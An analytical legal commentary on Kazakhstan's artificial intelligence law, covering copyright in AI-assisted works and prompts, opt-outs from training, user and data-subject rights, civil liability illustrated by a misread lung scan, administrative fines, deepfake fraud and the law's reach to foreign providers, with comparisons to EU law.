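Under the first paragraph of Article 23, copyright protects a work made with AI only if a person contributed creatively to it. Kazakhstan's Copyright Law already defines an author as a natural person, so this rule mostly confirms that using AI does not disqualify a human author. Article 16 adds that users may protect their rights in works they create with AI. The natural candidate for copyright is therefore the user rather than the company that owns the system.

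The law does not define how much a person must contribute. In *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2026), GRATA International expects editing, composition, narrative structure and artistic decisions to matter most, which is a sensible guide to the clear cases. Someone who asks for "a dragon over mountains" and keeps the first picture has contributed very little, but someone who combines several pictures, repaints the dragon and builds a story around it has probably done enough. The law also does not specify whether copyright covers the whole work or only the human part.

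Paragraph 2 protects text prompts that result from a person's intellectual creative activity. A long, inventive prompt would probably have counted as a literary work anyway, and a simple request still doesn't qualify. The paragraph is most useful to people who sell prompts. It gives little protection to a picture generated from a prompt, because copying the picture doesn't copy the prompt's words. Wolters Kluwer's *AI-Assisted Works and Human Creativity* adds that the same prompt can produce very different results, which makes it hard to prove that a disputed work came from a protected prompt.

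### The registered works

Qazpatent, the state body that keeps the copyright register, first faced the question in 2023, when an applicant sought to register a graphic novel made with ChatGPT 3.5 and the image generator Kandinsky 2.2. The application named a human author, but the book credited AI systems with the text and illustrations. Qazpatent refused registration because the two statements conflicted. The applicant then claimed only the composite work, meaning the selection and arrangement of the parts, and received a certificate for *Sparks of the Eastern Elephants* on 19 October 2023. Copying a single illustration from the book would probably not infringe that copyright.

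In late 2025, Qazpatent registered a novel, *Aisha against Albasty*, and separately registered the prompt its author used to generate it. This time the applicant did not have to present the novel as a composite work. The prompt is the only specific human contribution that Wolters Kluwer describes. If the author contributed nothing else, Qazpatent went well beyond the 2023 registration by treating a written prompt as enough to claim the generated text.

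But a certificate proves little about authorship. Qazpatent records a work within one working day and does not examine its originality. GRATA International expects the human contribution to be decisive for Qazpatent as well as the courts, but this is hard to reconcile with a procedure that never investigates that contribution. In 2023, the applicant's problem was an inconsistent form. If the book had not credited the AI systems, the application might well have succeeded at once, so applicants have an incentive not to disclose their use of AI.

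Courts decide disputes over authorship, and Wolters Kluwer found no reported Kazakh case on the originality of an AI-assisted work. Until there is one, authors have good reason to keep drafts, prompts and records of their edits. Crane IP (2026) gives companies similar advice about their employees' creative work.

### Training on other people's work

The other three paragraphs of Article 23 concern works used to train AI. Under paragraph 3, training does not count as free use for education or science, so a university cannot rely on those exceptions. Paragraph 5 permits training on a work unless the author or rights holder has prohibited it in machine-readable form.

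How an author should refuse AI training on their work is unclear. The law defines a machine-readable form as one that software can read and process automatically, and modern language models can read an ordinary sentence such as "do not train AI on my drawings". But Article 22 requires unambiguous recognition, which favours a standard code. Wolters Kluwer's *Kazakhstan Adopts AI Law* noted that no mechanism existed for complying with refusals, and the ministry's April rules are the obvious place for one. Article 23 does not cover the common case in which a fan reposts a drawing without the artist's refusal. It also does not require a developer to retrain a model when an author refuses later.

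Lawyers read paragraph 4 in different ways. In the unofficial English translation, training "shall not imply" the use of works in forms that belong to the author's personal and exclusive rights, such as reproduction, distribution and adaptation. Wolters Kluwer reads this as an exemption, because it treats training as a separate kind of use that does not exercise the author's exclusive rights. EY similarly writes that permitted training does not violate those rights. Crane IP reads the paragraph as a limit on developers, who gain no right to reproduce, adapt or distribute works without consent. The Russian verb in the Mazhilis text, *ne predpolagaet*, can have either meaning.

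Under the exemption reading, if an illustrator posts drawings online without refusing their use for AI training, a developer can train an image model on them without owing the illustrator payment or credit. The illustrator can still sue if the model later produces a near-copy of a drawing and someone publishes it, because that use is no longer training.

Crane IP's reading makes more sense in a milder form, in which the developer may make the copies needed for training but may not publish the collection or let the model reproduce the drawings. This leaves the illustrator in nearly the same position as the exemption reading. Under a strict version, the developer infringed copyright by downloading the drawings, because nobody can train a model on a picture without first copying it. Developers would then need every author's consent, so the permission in paragraph 5 would be useless and authors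 would have no reason to post a refusal.

The exemption reading causes more trouble for an illustrator who did refuse. A developer who ignores the refusal breaches paragraph 5, but if training does not involve exclusive rights, it is unclear whether the illustrator can use the ordinary remedies for copyright infringement. Wolters Kluwer says the power to refuse resembles a new exclusive right, which neither the Civil Code nor the Copyright Law yet recognises. An illustrator could also invoke the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, which protects the right of reproduction and restricts exceptions to it. Kazakhstan has ratified the convention, and Article 2 of the AI law gives ratified treaties priority.

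Parliament has not resolved the conflict. The companion law amended eleven statutes but not the Copyright Law, and the June 2026 amendments to the AI law did not change Articles 21 to 23.

### The EU's text-mining opt-out

EU law sets a similar default more clearly. The 2019 copyright directive treats copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material, as reproduction that needs an exception. Article 4 grants that exception for works the developer can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out, for example by machine-readable means for material online. The EU AI Act is drafted on the assumption that the exception covers the training of general-purpose models, although some copyright lawyers dispute this.

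The illustrator who posted no refusal would therefore probably lose in the EU too. An illustrator who did refuse is better off there, because the exception no longer applies and the copying is infringement. Unlike the EU exception, Kazakhstan's Article 23 also does not require lawful access to the work, so it does not expressly stop a developer from training on a pirated book. Kazakhstan is stricter about science, however, because a Kazakh university must respect an author's refusal, while research organisations in the EU may mine works for scientific research even if the author objects.

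Developers of general-purpose models in the EU must also have a policy for detecting when copyright holders have refused to let their works be used for training, and must publish a summary of their training data. Kazakhstan requires neither. Its law gives the owners of data libraries the right to ask how a model works, but doesn't give that right to the people who created the works in those libraries. An illustrator who refused may therefore never learn that a developer used the drawings anyway.

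## Liability, individual rights and fines

An illustrator has no right to ask whether a developer trained a model on their drawings, but the Republic of Kazakhstan's AI law does give some rights to the users of an AI system. Article 7 entitles them to complete information about how the system works and its limits. If it makes decisions about them, they may also know how the automated processing works, what follows from it and how to object. Article 16 lets users:

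- get an explanation of results that affect their rights, freedoms and legitimate interests;
- ask what data the system based a decision on;
- refuse to deal with an AI system, unless a law makes it compulsory.

Users have rights to an explanation and to information about data, but the user agreement helps determine how the company explains a result and how much it reveals about the data. The company can also cite trade secrets. Under Article 15, owners and possessors set the conditions of use, so the company that owes the information also writes the agreement that limits what it must disclose. It must let users read the agreement beforehand, but few customers can negotiate the terms.

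The right to refuse doesn't depend on the agreement, but the law does not require anyone to offer a human alternative. A customer who refuses to use a bank's chatbot may therefore find no human staff available.

It is also unclear who can use these rights. Article 7 of the early draft protected "every natural person" about whom an AI system makes decisions, but the signed law protects only the "user". When a bank scores a loan application, the law's definition of a user fits the loan officer better than the applicant. Parliament is very unlikely to have meant to let loan officers object to decisions about other people's loans, so a court might interpret "user" broadly enough to include the applicant. An applicant who types their details into the bank's app would have a stronger claim to be a user than one who hands papers to a clerk.

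### Consent to automated decisions

Kazakhstan's companion law gives people firmer rights by adding Article 19-1 to the personal data statute. The article protects the person the data describes, whether or not they use the system, and its protections do not depend on a user agreement. Automated processing may not create, change or end someone's rights and legitimate interests unless that person consents or a law allows it. The organisation must explain the procedure and its possible consequences and give people a chance to object. It has three working days to consider an objection and report the result, and the person can then appeal.

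But the rule covers only processing in which no one at the organisation or a third party takes part. If software rejects a loan applicant and a loan officer signs the rejection after a quick glance, the bank can argue that Article 19-1 does not apply. The equivalent rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The GDPR also generally entitles people to have a human intervene in automated decisions that are based on their consent. Kazakhstan's rule requires an answer but does not specify that a person must write it.

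A bank can also easily obtain consent from someone who needs a loan. The applicant can withdraw it later, and the organisation then has fifteen working days to stop processing the data or give reasons for refusing. The companion law does not specify whether withdrawal affects a decision the bank has already made.

The Institute of Parliamentarism criticised the early draft for giving people a right to object without setting any procedure or deadline. The companion law added the deadline. The Institute also pointed out that nobody can predict every consequence of a model that keeps learning, so explanations of "possible consequences" will probably be rather general.

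The rule may not apply to most government decisions. Vice-minister Dmitry Mun told senators that no AI in the state sector makes decisions without a person's signature, according to the Senate's transcript. He said the tax authorities have used algorithms for seven or eight years to choose cases for people to check. These human checks, though welcome, make it harder for a taxpayer to rely on Article 19-1.

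### Who pays for a misread scan?

Article 8 makes everyone involved in creating or operating an AI system liable according to their role at each stage of its life, as other laws provide. Article 21 makes owners and possessors responsible for keeping a system's output lawful. Under Article 24, the Civil Code governs claims for compensation, and under Article 30, other laws set the penalties. These articles do not specify how to divide a loss between several companies, so a victim has to rely mostly on general law.

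Suppose a private clinic in Almaty licenses a program that marks suspicious spots on lung scans. The program misses a tumour and the radiologist signs a clear report. Eight months later, another hospital finds the cancer. The software company is the program's owner, the clinic is its possessor and the radiologist is its user, but the patient has none of these roles.

The patient would probably sue the clinic first, because it provided the service and is responsible for its staff. The patient would have to prove harm, such as a worse prognosis, and show that the clinic's unlawful conduct caused it. Causation may be the hardest part to prove, because if the cancer was already untreatable at the first scan, finding it then might not have changed the outcome.

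Article 917 of the Civil Code presumes fault, so someone who caused harm must generally pay unless they prove that they were not to blame. The clinic would have to show, for example, that the scan was suitable for the program and that a competent radiologist would also have missed the tumour. Khamidullina and Greshnikov therefore seem too pessimistic when they write that the victim must prove fault, which they consider virtually impossible against a particular programmer or owner when the harm results from machine learning. The Code also makes sellers and manufacturers liable to consumers for defective goods and services regardless of fault, although it is less clear how a court would apply this to software.

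Who bears the final cost depends on what went wrong. Khamidullina and Greshnikov expect claims against the developer if it trained the model badly or left out safeguards, and against the owner or possessor if it ignored the instructions. If the software company had never trained the program to recognise this type of tumour, the clinic could compensate the patient and then try to recover the money from the company, though their contract might cap that claim. But if the clinic had used blurred scans that the manual excludes, it would probably have to bear the loss itself.

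Senator Ali Bektayev warned during the debate that causation would be hard to prove when someone relies on a mistaken AI recommendation, and he worried that voluntary insurance would leave victims unprotected. The signed law leaves insurance to other statutes, so a patient harmed by such a recommendation may still depend on what a clinic can afford to pay.

### What the healthcare bill would change

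On 25 November 2026, the Kurultai approved the first reading of a healthcare bill that would set safety requirements for medical AI. Under the bill, doctors would remain responsible for diagnoses and treatment decisions (Pokidaev, 2026, *Kazakhstan Moves to Regulate AI in Healthcare*). The bill needs two more readings, which one deputy expects by the end of the year. Separately, the Ministry of Healthcare drafted rules in May that would require clinical tests of diagnostic accuracy, a register of approved programs and safety monitoring of programs in use.

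The bill would strengthen the Almaty patient's case against the clinic, because the radiologist could not easily blame the software. Test results might show how often the software misses tumours. But the clinic could cite the software's place on the register as evidence that it had chosen carefully. The patient would still have to prove that the delay caused harm.

The bill would also put hospital scans in a single system and let patients see their health information online, which should make it easier to get a second opinion on the original scan.

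According to Pokidaev, more than 700 healthcare facilities in Kazakhstan use AI, and a program called Cerebra has analysed the scans of over 23,500 patients with suspected strokes since September 2025. Another program, Alima, fills in medical records for 4,205 doctors. In a pilot project, it cut the time spent on paperwork for a simple appointment from six minutes to 90 seconds. Under the bill, medical staff would be responsible for the accuracy of what they enter in digital systems, so doctors would have good reason to check the records Alima fills in.

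### The missing developer

The Institute of Parliamentarism asked early on whether the developer, the operator or the user would be liable for a system's mistakes. It wanted rules for tracing where an error arose, and warned of a legal vacuum in which nobody was really liable. Parliament kept the clause about roles and added that liability is as "established by the laws", which still leaves the question to other statutes.

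In 2026, Khamidullina and Greshnikov made much the same criticism, noting that the law does not define developers, distributors or integrators, the companies that build AI into a customer's systems. A developer is not always an owner, possessor or user, the three roles in the law. For example, if a hospital chain commissions a scan program and takes title to it, the developer is no longer its owner and may never be its possessor or user. They propose strict liability for developers, without proof of fault, when harm comes from a system's architecture, missing safeguards or built-in bias. They would also limit users' liability where the developer left out basic safeguards.

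In the Senate, Senator Sovetbek Medebayev asked who would be liable for AI inside machines, citing a Yandex robot that blocked a government motorcade. Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, who led work on the bill, defended the existing approach. She said liability for conventional systems falls on whoever has operational control and on the developer, in proportions that depend on their contracts, as with any other product. She wanted separate laws for highly autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles, because no single approach would suit every industry.

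Her argument is fairly strong on compensation. A court deciding a tort claim asks who caused the harm, so it can hold a developer liable even though the AI law does not define the term. A hospital and a software house also know more about their project than Parliament does and can divide the risk by contract, though the patient has no say in it. The missing definition matters more before anything goes wrong, because the duties to manage risks and keep documentation bind only owners and possessors. The software house may escape both duties, even if nobody else understands how it trained the model.

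The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it was not at fault. If the scan had been misread in Prague, the patient would still have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But a court could order the software company to disclose evidence, and would presume a defect if the company refused. The court could also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult and the patient's claim was at least likely to be true.

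If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can usually also sue its importer or authorised representative. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data, but not discrimination or a refused loan, so it would help the patient much more than the loan applicant.

### The fines in Article 641-1

Ulitin's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* lists two offences in Article 641-1 of Kazakhstan's Code of Administrative Offences. One is misleading people by failing to tell them that content was made with AI. The other covers harm to people's health or well-being and the creation of false, discriminatory or otherwise harmful information. The early draft limited the second offence to owners and possessors who had failed to manage their system's risks.

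The draft also referred to "prohibited" information. The Institute of Parliamentarism recommended "false" instead, and Ulitin's wording suggests that Parliament agreed. The Institute also warned of an overlap with Article 456-2, which already punishes spreading false information. It suggested using that article against whoever started the publication and Article 641-1 against an owner who had failed to control the system.

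That would be a sensible way to treat the student in Shymkent who posts a fake confession by a singer. It is less clear whether the student could also be fined for the missing label, because Ulitin writes that the offence covers "owners or users", but the labelling duty falls only on owners and possessors.

Kazakhstan sets the fines in monthly calculation indices (MCI), worth 4,325 tenge each in 2026:

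| Offender | First violation | Repeated violation |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 15 MCI (64,875 tenge) | 30 MCI (129,750 tenge) |
| Small business or non-profit | 20 MCI (86,500 tenge) | 50 MCI (216,250 tenge) |
| Medium-sized business | 30 MCI (129,750 tenge) | 70 MCI (302,750 tenge) |
| Large business | 100 MCI (432,500 tenge) | 200 MCI (865,000 tenge) |

The largest fine is therefore 200 × 4,325 = 865,000 tenge, or about €1,570 at the exchange rate of June 2026. Under the EU AI Act, a large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. For an undisclosed deepfake, the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent. The €15 million is more than 9,000 times Kazakhstan's largest fine, which does not increase with turnover.

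As Ulitin describes it, Article 641-1 also has no separate fine for operating a system with a banned capability. A shop that secretly reads its customers' emotions would break the AI law, but the state might have to punish it under personal data rules.

Suspension could be a much more serious penalty than a fine. QazMonitor's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Lack of AI Content Labeling* reports that large companies that repeat a violation may have their AI systems temporarily suspended or completely banned. A bank would probably lose far more from a month without its credit model than from a fine of 865,000 tenge. Khamidullina and Greshnikov consider the fines insignificant for medium-sized and large businesses, and expect reputational damage to matter more. That is plausible for a bank, but much less so for an anonymous website that publishes deepfakes.

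There is little evidence yet of how strictly officials will enforce the article. In June 2026, Khamidullina and Greshnikov described court practice as well developed on personal data breaches but not on AI. That month, Caravan reported in *МВД: с начала года за фейки к ответственности привлекли 59 человек* that the Ministry of Internal Affairs had counted 59 people held liable for fakes since the start of the year. The figure does not show how many used AI or whether any case involved Article 641-1. Labelling cases would have been hard to bring before mid-April, when the AI ministry approved its rules for machine-readable marks.

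### Deepfakes and criminal law

The Senate's debate on deepfakes began when Serik Shaidarov described fraudsters who imitate relatives on video calls and ask for money. Mun replied that the ministry was working with other agencies on systems to detect such calls, and that the state also had to control imports of SIM cards and block mass calling. The Senate's chairman, Maulen Ashimbayev, objected that the problem was wider than phone calls. He said social networks were full of fake statements and appeals for money in the names of well-known people, and he wanted the people behind them to face liability for fraud, blackmail or illegal fundraising.

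Smyshlyayeva agreed, but gave two reasons for leaving criminal liability out of the AI laws: changes to the Criminal Code needed their own bill, and experts struggle to detect good deepfakes unless a victim complains. She added that most countries punish people for what they do with a deepfake, such as committing fraud or damaging a reputation, rather than for making one.

The difficulty of detecting deepfakes is not a strong reason against creating a separate offence. Prosecutors would usually start from a victim's complaint, and they need to identify the deepfake whether the charge is fraud or a new offence. The international comparison is more persuasive. Fraud is already a crime whatever tool the offender uses, and a crime of making deepfakes would also cover satire and films unless Parliament wrote exceptions.

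Smyshlyayeva and her colleagues had instead proposed changing the fraud article in a different bill. Using an "information system" already made fraud an aggravated offence, but she considered the term too narrow to cover many AI systems. The proposal replaced it with the wider term "object of informatization", which includes AI systems.

Under the change, cloning a daughter's voice to get money from her mother would more clearly count as aggravated fraud. But the wider term also includes ordinary software, so many online frauds that involve no AI could be punished more heavily too. The June 2026 amendments to the AI law left its articles on liability and compensation unchanged.

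### Foreign providers and state bodies

An early draft from the Parliament of Kazakhstan limited the law to relations that arise on Kazakhstan's territory. The signed law has no such general clause, although its ban on dangerous capabilities applies "on the territory" of Kazakhstan. An American company that serves Kazakh customers from servers abroad could argue that it neither creates nor operates its system in Kazakhstan.

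The Institute of Parliamentarism foresaw that Kazakhstan's law might not reach foreign platforms, which people in the country can freely use. It proposed that anyone who used, deployed or distributed a foreign system in Kazakhstan be responsible for the legality of its output if that output significantly affected Kazakh users. Parliament did not include this rule in the law.

The Institute's proposal would have helped in some cases, for example by making a clinic that uploads scans to a foreign website answerable for the results. Such a clinic may currently be only a user, whereas one that runs on its own computers a foreign program for analyzing scans is already the program's possessor. But the word "used" could have made a schoolchild responsible for whatever a foreign chatbot wrote. A rule limited to businesses that deploy or resell foreign systems would have avoided this. The EU puts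 the duties on the foreign provider itself, and requires providers of high-risk systems and most general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU.

Kazakhstan's law covers the state more broadly than the EU AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Kazakhstan's law has no such exclusion, and Article 5 requires state bodies and their officials to obey it. The security services are exempt from the data-sharing duties but not from the bans or the labelling rules. However, other laws can authorise social scoring and emotion recognition, and secrecy would make violations hard for outsiders to discover.

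Ulitin lists fines for individuals, businesses and non-profit organisations, but no separate category for ministries or officials. Senator Bekbol Orynbasarov asked who would bear the risk if a government algorithm failed and caused losses. Mun said that his ministry reviews the purpose, technical specification and budget of state systems in advance, and makes sure that a person takes the final decision. He did not describe a special compensation scheme. Someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty state algorithm would therefore have to rely on the Civil Code, as would the patient with the misread scan.
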